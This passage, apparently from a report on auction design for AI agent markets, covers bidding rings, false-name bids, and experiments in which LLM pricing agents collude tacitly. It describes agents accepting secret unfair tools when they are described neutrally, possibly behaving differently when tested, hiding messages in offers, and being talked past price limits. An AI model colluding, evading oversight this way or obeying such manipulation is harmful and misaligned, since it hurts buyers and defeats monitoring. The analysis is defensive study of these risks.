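Even the first-price format protects a seller only if the ring cannot control its members' bids. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2007) found that a ring with such control can suppress competition among its members in both first-price and second-price auctions. Software agents could probably set up this control easily, by handing their bids to a mediator or signing a contract with penalties. These are the third school's tools, and they would work as well for a cartel as for honest traders.

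A ring whose members keep their values private must also find out which of them should bid. Graham and Marshall (1987) studied rings at second-price and ascending auctions, and *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* describes their solution, a preliminary auction called a knockout that is in effect a truthful mechanism. The members report their values to a "ring centre", and only the member who reports the highest value goes on to the real auction. In the pallet example, the printing firm pays the wholesaler 40 and gives the centre the 25 it saved through collusion. Its total cost is 65, as in an honest second-price auction, so it has no reason to lie to the ring. The centre pays every member a fixed sum set in advance, and its receipts match its payments only on average.

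### One bidder with two names

A firm with no partner to collude with can invent one by bidding under a second name. Suppose the wholesaler sells two pallets, A and B, under the VCG rule, which charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others. One firm needs both pallets and values the pair at 100, while a rival also needs both and values them at 80. If both bid honestly, the first firm wins and pays 80.

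The rival instead enters as two bidders, one offering 100 for A and the other offering 100 for B. Their bids total 200, so they win. If either false bidder were removed, the highest total value the remaining bidders could get would be 100, the same as they get when it takes part, so each false bidder pays nothing. The rival gets both pallets free, the surplus falls from 100 to 80, and the wholesaler's revenue falls from 80 to zero.

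Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, work through a more cautious version, in which each false name bids 80 and pays 20. In general, two false bids of b, with b between 50 and 100, cost 200 − 2b in total, so the trick is profitable when b is above 60. It is still risky because, unlike honest bidding, it requires guessing what others will bid. If two other firms each offered 90 for a single pallet, a rival bidding 100 under each name would pay 180 for a pair worth 80 to it.

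A bidder can also abandon a name after the auction. Suppose one firm offers 100 for both pallets and another offers 40 for A. A third firm wants only B, which is worth 20 to it, and would lose if it bid honestly. It bids 100 for A under one name and 60 for B under another. It wins A for 40 and B for nothing, then keeps B and never pays for A. A deposit of more than 20 would make this unprofitable but would also tie up honest bidders' money.

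No redesign of the payments can fully solve the problem. A rule is *false-name-proof* if bidding honestly under a single name is always a best choice. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no auction of several items can be both false-name-proof and efficient for all valuations. Their argument compares three cases, in each of which a competitor offers 100 for the two pallets together:

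- One firm values A at 80 and another values B at 80. Efficiency requires that each gets its pallet. Neither can be charged more than about 21, because a firm with a value of 21 would also win, and a firm with a value of 80 could pretend to be that firm.
- A single firm values each pallet at 80 and the pair at 160. It could enter as the two firms in the first case and pay about 42 in all, so an auction that is false-name-proof must charge it no more than that.
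- A single firm values each pallet at 40 and the pair at 80. Efficiency requires that the competitor wins. But this firm can claim a value of 80 per pallet, get both for about 42 and gain 38.

VCG is safe from false names if a new bidder always adds less to the total surplus when more bidders are already present, and if the auction accepts only valuations that fit this pattern. Identical pallets satisfy the condition when each extra one is worth no more to a firm than the last. Items that are worth more together than apart, such as delivery stops along the same road for a carrier, can violate it. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that such items are often the reason for selling several things in one auction.

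### The price of immunity

An organiser can make an auction false-name-proof by giving up some efficiency. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that, under mild conditions and without lotteries, no such auction of m different items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the largest possible surplus.

In their worst case, one bidder offers 100 for all the items together, a second offers just under 100 for one item, and each remaining item has its own bidder offering just under 50. With four items, the small bids add up to almost 250. But the auction must sell everything to the first bidder, for a surplus of 100, because if the small bidders could win, an agent could profit by posing as several of them.

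The simplest false-name-proof rule is to sell all the items as one bundle in a second-price auction. Bidding under an extra name can then only raise the price the bidder pays. The table compares this rule's guarantee with the ceiling.

| Number of items | One bundle | Highest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |

Iwasaki and colleagues also designed an auction that reaches the ceiling when each bidder wants only one particular bundle. These figures describe the worst case, but ordinary auctions may do much better. If the items are only mildly complementary, plain VCG still secures a fixed share of the surplus in equilibrium despite false names. An organiser that cares more about efficiency than revenue may therefore reasonably keep VCG.

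Voting is even harder to protect against false identities. Conitzer and Yokoo report that, with two options, the best false-name-proof rule picks the option that everyone voted for and tosses a coin if anyone disagrees. If 100 agents vote for one option and a single agent votes for the other, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen.

### Raising prices without an agreement

In a ring, somebody offers a payment and somebody else accepts it. Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this *tacit* collusion, as opposed to an explicit agreement.

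Many of the experiments use a simulated market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied with two sellers in 2020. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four sellers, in which each unit costs 1 to supply. In a single round, if each seller chooses the most profitable price given the others' prices, the price is 1.33 and each earns 0.08. If the four acted as a monopoly, the price would be 2.05 and each would earn 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round. If the others then charge 1.33 in every later round, the cut is more profitable overall only if the chance of another round is below about 0.54.

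Calvano's sellers used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each price tends to earn in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish a price cut, and then return to the high price. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds, told them to maximise long-run profit, and let them keep short notes. These agents also raised prices quickly, without communicating, and expressed concern about price wars in their notes. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents with one set of instructions wrote more about sustaining prices, while agents with another wrote more about undercutting.

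Some evidence comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. For language models, most of the evidence comes from simulations, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) identifies few studies of agents trading together in a live market.

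Researchers also disagree about why the prices rise. Some of Calvano's critics argue that the programs explored too few prices to learn that cutting them would be profitable. Aldridge describes work on financial markets by Dou and colleagues, who distinguish collusion that rests on threats from collusion that results from similar programs learning the same mistaken lesson. The difference matters for policy because sellers cannot punish price cuts they cannot observe, but a shared mistake may persist even then.

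More recent experiments gave the agents more ways to coordinate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which buyers and sellers trade continuously. Language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure to perform could keep colluding despite it. Greater collusion often came with lower overall earnings for the sellers, so high asking prices don't prove that a cartel is succeeding.

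Bidders can also collude by keeping their bids low. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in ten-round games lowered their bids together until they reached the best result for the group. But their instructions told them to signal with a low bid and to punish a rival that exploited it, so the experiment does not show that agents are inclined to collude. A firm might create such instructions unintentionally. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which software that automatically improved the agents' prompts found instructions that kept prices near the monopoly level, and these also worked in new markets.

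### Invitations to collude

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested more directly whether agents were inclined to collude, by offering them a way to do so that they could refuse. The agents played a four-player game, either a bluffing card game or a contest to gather apples while keeping a shared river clean. One agent could accept a private channel to another player or a secret strategic hint for the two of them. The agent was told that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The tool took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed.

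Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, these two models accepted as well.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
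| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the explicitly unfair offer but then accepted it under neutral wording. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when someone describes a cartel as a "partnership". The original refusals are also hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down even fair tools that were open to every player, whereas Qwen2.5-72B accepted those.

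Agents could collude only with a willing partner, which limited the damage. GPT-4.1 accepted every private channel, but it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and only 30 percent of its offers led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play games with the tools. In the card game, agents with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31 percent of the time, down from 98 percent, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. These agents were playing games rather than trading, and the larger models took part only in the test of acceptance. Still, the promises resemble the agreement in a bidding ring not to bid against each other.

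### When the sellers differ

Heterogeneous agents might find it harder to collude because each must predict a rival that reasons differently. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using pairs of sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told a "patient" agent to maximise long-run profit and a "short-sighted" one to consider only the current round.

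| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two patient language models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One language model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Only one seller can see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |

The language model kept its prices steady as a signal of cooperation, but the Q-learner did not respond, and the two never settled in 1,000 rounds. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it. Adding sellers limited price increases only after a point. Three patient language models raised prices by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by 3 percent.

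The effect was weaker with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers priced 57 percent above the competitive level. Making one of them short-sighted reduced this only to 36 percent, and hiding one seller's prices reduced it to 42 percent.

Lee compared models from four developers in the four-seller market, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as it allowed. The sellers could not communicate. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each, and scored profits from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). In the table, the diagonal shows markets in which all four sellers used the same model, and the other cells show markets in which two sellers used one model and two used another.

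| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

Fully mixed markets, with one seller of each kind, scored 0.02. On average, mixed markets scored 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee stresses that the fully mixed market was significantly less collusive than the uniform ones, but none of the individual effects is statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The large differences in score are between models. A market can also score low when its prices are high. The all-GPT markets averaged a price of 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that the sellers drove customers away.

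In another experiment that Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a market where firms choose how much to produce. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A market operator therefore can't rely on a mix of developers to keep prices down, though mixing language models with a quite different kind of algorithm may help.

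Sharing a base model still makes one step of collusion easier, which is settling on a common price. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, however, the sellers stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. Aldridge makes the general point that a market that copes well with random errors may not cope with errors that many agents share.

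In the later rounds, the threat of retaliation also did little to keep prices high in these markets. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. An agent that noticed this could have kept undercutting them at little risk, so some of the collusion may last only until a more capable competitor enters the market.

### Defences and what they cost

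A rule is *group-strategy-proof* if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. In Yokoo and colleagues' example of such a rule, the seller of a single item sets a price in advance and draws the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. If the price of the pallet were 50, the firms that value it at 65 and 90 would both enter, with equal chances of getting it. The pallet's expected value to its buyer would then be 77.5 instead of 90, an average loss of 12.5. The definition doesn't cover side payments, so the printing firm could still bribe the other to stay out. This bribe would do no harm, because the wholesaler would still receive 50 and the pallet would go to the firm that values it most.

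The same rule is very weak against false names. If the firm with a value of 65 entered nine times, it would win nine draws out of ten. Protection against false names does not prevent rings either, so a designer has to deal with the two problems separately. Suppose one firm prefers pallet A and another prefers pallet B, and each values its favourite at 10, the other pallet at 9 and the pair at 18. VCG is false-name-proof here, and each firm gets its favourite for 8. If both falsely report no value for the other firm's favourite, each still gets its own but pays nothing.

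A reserve price, below which the seller will not sell, limits how much a ring can save. With a reserve of 60, the ring in the original pallet auction would save 5 instead of 25. But the wholesaler would lose the sale if no firm valued the pallet at 60 or more.

The usual remedy for false names is to check identities, but an organiser need not check all of them. Conitzer and Yokoo show that it is enough to ask for proof of identity for at least two names in every set of bids that one agent could have used to its advantage. In the two-pallet auction, the organiser would ask for proof for both winning names. The rival could provide it for only one, the organiser would remove the other, and the bid under the remaining name would lose. An organiser can also deter false names by, for example, charging a fee for each name, but the fee must exceed what an agent could gain from an extra one.

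Checks on AI agents need to verify the principal, because one firm may legitimately run dozens of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers examining Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that systems for proving a user is a unique person do not work for agents, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. No current standard guarantees that two agents represent separate parties. A2A's signed agent cards confirm who issued a card, but two issuers may have the same owner. Until someone checks ownership, the guarantees of VCG, majority voting and the posted-price lottery all depend on the assumption that agents represent separate parties, which the protocol does not enforce. Records of past conduct have the same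 weakness, because one operator's agents can praise each other.

Limits on communication make explicit collusion harder. An organiser can ban private messages between bidders and withhold rivals' past prices. In Keppo and colleagues' first experiment, withholding this data from just one seller cut the price increase from 22 to 7 percent. But traders use the same records to identify unreliable partners, so hiding them weakens reputation as a safeguard. Agents may also be able to get around a ban on private messages by hiding messages inside ordinary-looking offers.

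Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that a simple instruction lowered the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to those that short-sighted sellers charged. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the prompt failed, while enforcement from outside the agents worked. A firm that profits from high prices also has little reason to write such an instruction, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it did.

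Competition law deals best with explicit agreements. Paying a rival to stay out of an auction is bid rigging, even if software makes the payment. Tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because existing antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes. A senior official at the US Department of Justice has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", but legal scholars are still debating who should be liable when no person intended to collude. Firms that share data have been a clearer target for the department. Its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on the exchange of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their results on data access as supporting that approach.

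Lee's results also make it harder to decide whom to punish. Gemini sellers usually set the high price, but DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more by charging slightly less. Fining the firm that raised prices would therefore miss the firms that profited most. Forcing a firm to replace its agent may not work either. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), collusion that had formed under a reward continued after the reward stopped. If the reward remained, the agent that was not replaced drew its new partner into the collusion, even when the partner was a different model. Wiping the agents' memories completely ended the collusion, but wiping them partially often did not.

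## What can be checked from outside an opaque agent

Suppose two agents each bid 65 for the pallet in a sealed auction. One represents a firm that values the pallet at 65, and it bids honestly. The other represents the printing firm, which values the pallet at 90, and it shades its bid. Their messages are identical, so nobody who sees only the messages can tell which agent is honest.

A longer negotiation doesn't reveal whether an agent is honest about its value. An agent with a value of 90 can run an honest agent's strategy with 65 in place of its own value. It then reacts to every offer, question and deadline exactly as an honest agent with a value of 65 would. A dishonest agent can therefore produce any record of messages that an honest one could.

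An operator can learn somewhat more from the records of many agents. If it knows that firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a thousand bids all come in below 50, then about half of the agents must be understating their values. The operator still can't tell which ones, because a bid of 40 could come from a firm with a value of 40 or a firm with a value of 80. In an open market, the operator seldom knows how values are spread.

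### Testing agents with known values

A tester who assigns an agent's valuation can compare it with the agent's bid, as Albayaydh and Zhao did in their auction experiment. Their scoring software initially read the first number in each reply as the bid, so it mistook Llama 4 Scout's numbered reasoning steps for bids and made the model look less honest than it was. After the correction, the model had a perfect record over 30 trials, but an agent that misreports one time in ten would also pass all 30 about 4 percent of the time.

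The result covers only the model and instructions that were tested. The printing firm could submit an agent with instructions to bid what the pallet is worth, then deploy it with instructions to bid 70 percent of that. The agent's supplier could also replace the model with a newer one, and the A2A messages would not show the change. Even with the same model and instructions, some agents may behave differently when they recognise a test.

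Secure hardware can partly remedy this by signing a statement that identifies the program it is running. A marketplace could then confirm that the deployed agent is the one that passed. But the firm would still supply the valuation, and if that valuation is false, even an honest agent will bid falsely.

### What a checker can confirm

| Time of check | Examples | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
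| As each message arrives | Turn order, deadlines, limits on the agent's authority | The protocol's rules and, for authority, a limit signed by the principal |
| After the event | Correct payments, delivery of dry paper | All the bids, or an inspection of the goods |
| Never, from messages alone | True valuation, intent | Knowledge of the principal's affairs and the agent's reasoning |

Checking messages against rules is easy, but the rules have to be written correctly. In the bargaining format that Albayaydh and Zhao propose, each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can change the deadline once the task exists. Under another rule, the shares of a good that the two sides claim in their latest offers cannot total more than 100 percent. Read literally, this rule would stop one agent from asking for 60 percent after the other had asked for 60 percent, even though competing claims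 like these are a normal part of bargaining.

Another rule forbids an agent from making its offer worse for itself twice in a row without giving a reason code. When price is the only issue, any observer can see that paying 70 is worse for the printer than paying 65. If the delivery day changes as well, the checker needs the printer's valuation to tell whether the new offer is worse. Albayaydh and Zhao had the valuations because they assigned them, but a commercial checker would not have them.

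Checking the outcome afterwards can require as much disclosure. In the carriers' auction, anyone who saw all the reports could recalculate that Ash owes 24 and Birch owes 22. But publishing them would also show each of the three carriers what its rivals' trips are worth before the next auction.

An agent's intent cannot be checked from outside, even when every trade is public. In Anthropic's book market, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that the people they represented had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). Someone who saw only the swap could not have known whether the agent was being generous or had made a mistake.

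*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that a check also has to cover the point in dispute. Suppose both sides know that the paper being sold costs the seller 60, and both agents follow the rule of splitting the estimated surplus equally. The seller's agent estimates that the paper is worth 90 to the buyer and asks for 75. The buyer's agent has different information, estimates the value at 70 and offers 65. It refuses to pay 75, so there is no trade. Proof that the seller's agent followed the rule would not change this, because the buyer's agent doubts the estimate of 90. Evidence for that estimate might persuade it. Proof about the rule would be useful if the buyer's agent instead suspected the seller's agent of charging more than the rule allowed.

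Xie also finds that sellers have too little incentive to pay for verification when buyers get part of the benefit, and too much when the proof helps sellers charge a higher price.

### Consistent choices

When an agent makes many choices, an observer can test whether any fixed valuation explains them all. Suppose an agent buys paper and ink. In one week paper costs 2 a unit and ink costs 1, and the agent buys 4 units of paper and 1 of ink. The next week the prices are reversed, and it buys 1 unit of paper and 4 of ink. It spends 9 each week, although the other week's basket would have cost only 6. The first purchase implies that it prefers the basket with more paper, and the second implies the opposite, so no fixed valuation fits both.

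Albayaydh and Zhao report that Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong tested successive GPT models against textbook standards of rational choice in 2023 and found that later generations came closer to meeting them. This is useful to a principal who wants a competent agent but does little for the other side, because an agent can be perfectly consistent while treating every item as worth 70 percent of its real value. An honest agent can also fail a consistency test if its principal's needs change, for example when a press breaks down.

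The method does catch careless lies. If the printer's agent tells one supplier that 70 is its absolute limit and pays another 74 the same afternoon, the two suppliers can expose the lie by comparing notes. But a more capable agent will keep its claims consistent with its actions, and suppliers that compare notes can also fix prices.

### Checking the auctioneer

Bidders have the same difficulty with whoever runs the protocol. If the auctioneer in the sealed second-price auction invents a bid of 89, the printing firm sees only its own bid of 90 and the price, which would both be the same if a real rival had bid 89.

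Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li's *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020) calls an auction credible if the auctioneer has no reason to cheat even when nobody could detect it. The paper considers single-item auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue, which requires a reserve price. If bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and an unsold pallet is worthless to the wholesaler, the best reserve is 50. No revenue-maximizing auction of this kind can be truthful, credible and finished in one round, but any two of these properties can be combined.

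| Format, with the best reserve | One round | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer would have to cheat without knowing the printing firm's limit. Suppose the last real rival quits at 65. The auctioneer could pretend that someone is still bidding and push the price to 70. It knows only that the printing firm's value lies between 65 and 100, so the firm will stay in with probability 30/35. The auctioneer would earn 60 on average, less than the 65 it could have had for certain. In the sealed auction, it has already read the firm's bid of 90, so it can cheat without this risk.

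In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so under the rules an invented rival bid cannot raise the price. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) argues that this is not enough to protect bidders. Suppose the printing firm's agent wins with a bid of 66, and the auctioneer then asks for 80, claiming that a rival has offered more. The firm would still gain 10 at that price, so its agent has reason to pay. The guarantee holds only if bidders can commit to refusing any price above their bid. Software agents could make this commitment more easily than people, for example through a payment system that rejects any charge above the signed bid.

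Advertising exchanges run auctions in milliseconds, which leaves no time for many rounds. According to *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), the desire for transparency led major exchanges to switch from truthful second-price auctions to first-price ones.

### Sealing bids from the auctioneer

Cryptography offers another way out of the trilemma. Under *commit-and-reveal*, each bidder combines its bid with a long random number and publishes a fingerprint of the two, called a hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the bid. If the bid were hashed alone, an auctioneer could hash every price from 1 to 100 and look for a match. Once all the hashes are public, the bidders reveal their bids and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that no bid has changed.

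The order of these steps is essential. The auction format that Albayaydh and Zhao propose for A2A includes a hash, but the same message gives the auctioneer the bid itself, so the auctioneer can still read the bid of 90 and invent one of 89. To prevent that, the first message must contain only the hash, and all bidders must see the full list of hashes before anyone reveals a bid.

An auctioneer could respond by committing in advance to several bids under false names, such as 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95. After the real bidders reveal their bids, it could open the four false bids below 90, which raises the price from 65 to 85, and leave the other two sealed. A deposit of more than 10 for each unopened commitment, payable to the winner, would make this unprofitable.

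*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* presents a two-round auction that is truthful and maximises revenue, under some conditions on how bidders' values are distributed. The auctioneer cannot profit by cheating unless it breaks standard cryptography.

Opening the bids still exposes the losers' figures. *Zero-knowledge proofs* can avoid this because they establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An auctioneer could prove that 65 is the second-highest committed bid without opening the others.

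None of these tools can show whether a bidder is honest. A commitment shows that the printing firm's agent bid 65 and has not changed its bid, but not whether the pallet is worth 65 to the firm. It also cannot show whether two bidders have agreed not to compete or belong to the same owner.

### Limits that talk can undo

A conventional program keeps its price limit in a variable that incoming messages cannot change. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as one stream of text, and only its training inclines it to prioritize the principal's instructions. Another agent can therefore write something the model treats as an instruction, as the winning value-claimer in the MIT competition did. It can also claim that the principal has approved a higher price, or keep arguing. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving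 away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Those messages came from people, but an agent can send the same kinds of message to thousands of shops at once.

Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their message-checking layer cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message has the correct format. The layer made results more consistent in their trading task, but they did not test it against an opponent trying to manipulate the other agent.

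A protocol can limit the damage by separating binding offers from conversation. Agents may write whatever they like to each other, but only a structured message with a price field creates an obligation. The printing firm can then put a small conventional program between its model and that field to block any price above 90, so the firm will not pay 95 whatever the wholesaler's agent writes.

The wholesaler's agent could still talk the model up from 65 to 89, so this arrangement protects the firm only from a deal worse than no deal. It also doesn't keep the limit secret if the model knows it. The firm could instead give the model a target of 75 and keep the limit of 90 in the conventional program, which the model would have to ask before offering more than 75. A pause at 75 might give the wholesaler a hint about the limit, but a much weaker one than the number itself.

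The case for separating offers from free text rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Albayaydh and Zhao cite recent work on training models for bilateral trade, which found that this separation makes it much easier to calculate what each side gains. That helps with scoring and auditing, but it doesn't show how well the separation resists manipulation.

### Proposals for agent markets

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes an exchange through which people's personal agents would negotiate. Gateways confirm each sender's identity, check that its messages fit a declared format and limit how often it can send them. One agent calls for proposals, others reply with offers, and a policy determines how long the first agent waits before choosing. The exchange was fast and stable in tests with up to 12 agents. A 12-hour run carried 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds.

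The agents in these tests were short Python scripts with no private valuations to misstate, and they could not be persuaded of anything. In the two-minute runs under the strictest policy, Lorenzoni and colleagues recorded no acceptances, because a round counted as complete once every offer had arrived. They conclude that stricter policies improve fairness, but they report only delays and message counts. They also write that format checks reduce the threat of planted instructions, but they do not test this. A format check can confirm that a field contains text, but a planted instruction is also text. The experiments support LLM-X as a message system but do not test its value for honest negotiation.

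Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the wider problem through its Scaling Trust programme, which aims to let agents coordinate, negotiate and verify claims with one another on people's behalf.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) recounts an October 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. One idea is for users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check back with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 describes the broader project as a search for "negotiating norms" between models. The account relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

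A signed mandate would let a counterparty check an agent's authority. But if the printing firm's mandate stated its ceiling of 90, the wholesaler would learn it. The firm could instead publish a broader authority, such as permission to spend up to 500 on paper, and keep the 90 private. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an offer lies within the signed limit without revealing that limit. Only some norms of conduct can be checked from a transcript, which shows whether an agent posed as its opponent's principal but not whether it lied about what the paper was worth.

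A mandate that records only an agent's instructions would also omit its model, which mattered more in Anthropic's own experiment. Colliander reports that 201 employees took part in the book market. Ruthless instructions raised an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from the company's cheapest model to the stronger Opus raised it six times as much. The researchers point out that human brokers must pass licensing exams, and suggest that agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Such a licence would have to name the model and expire when the model changed.

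Checks on individual agents can also miss what happens when many of them interact. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own. Standard terms and going prices could form in the same way, without anyone choosing them, even if every bargain was properly authorised. Finding such a pattern would require examining trades across the whole market, and no single principal has a record of them all.
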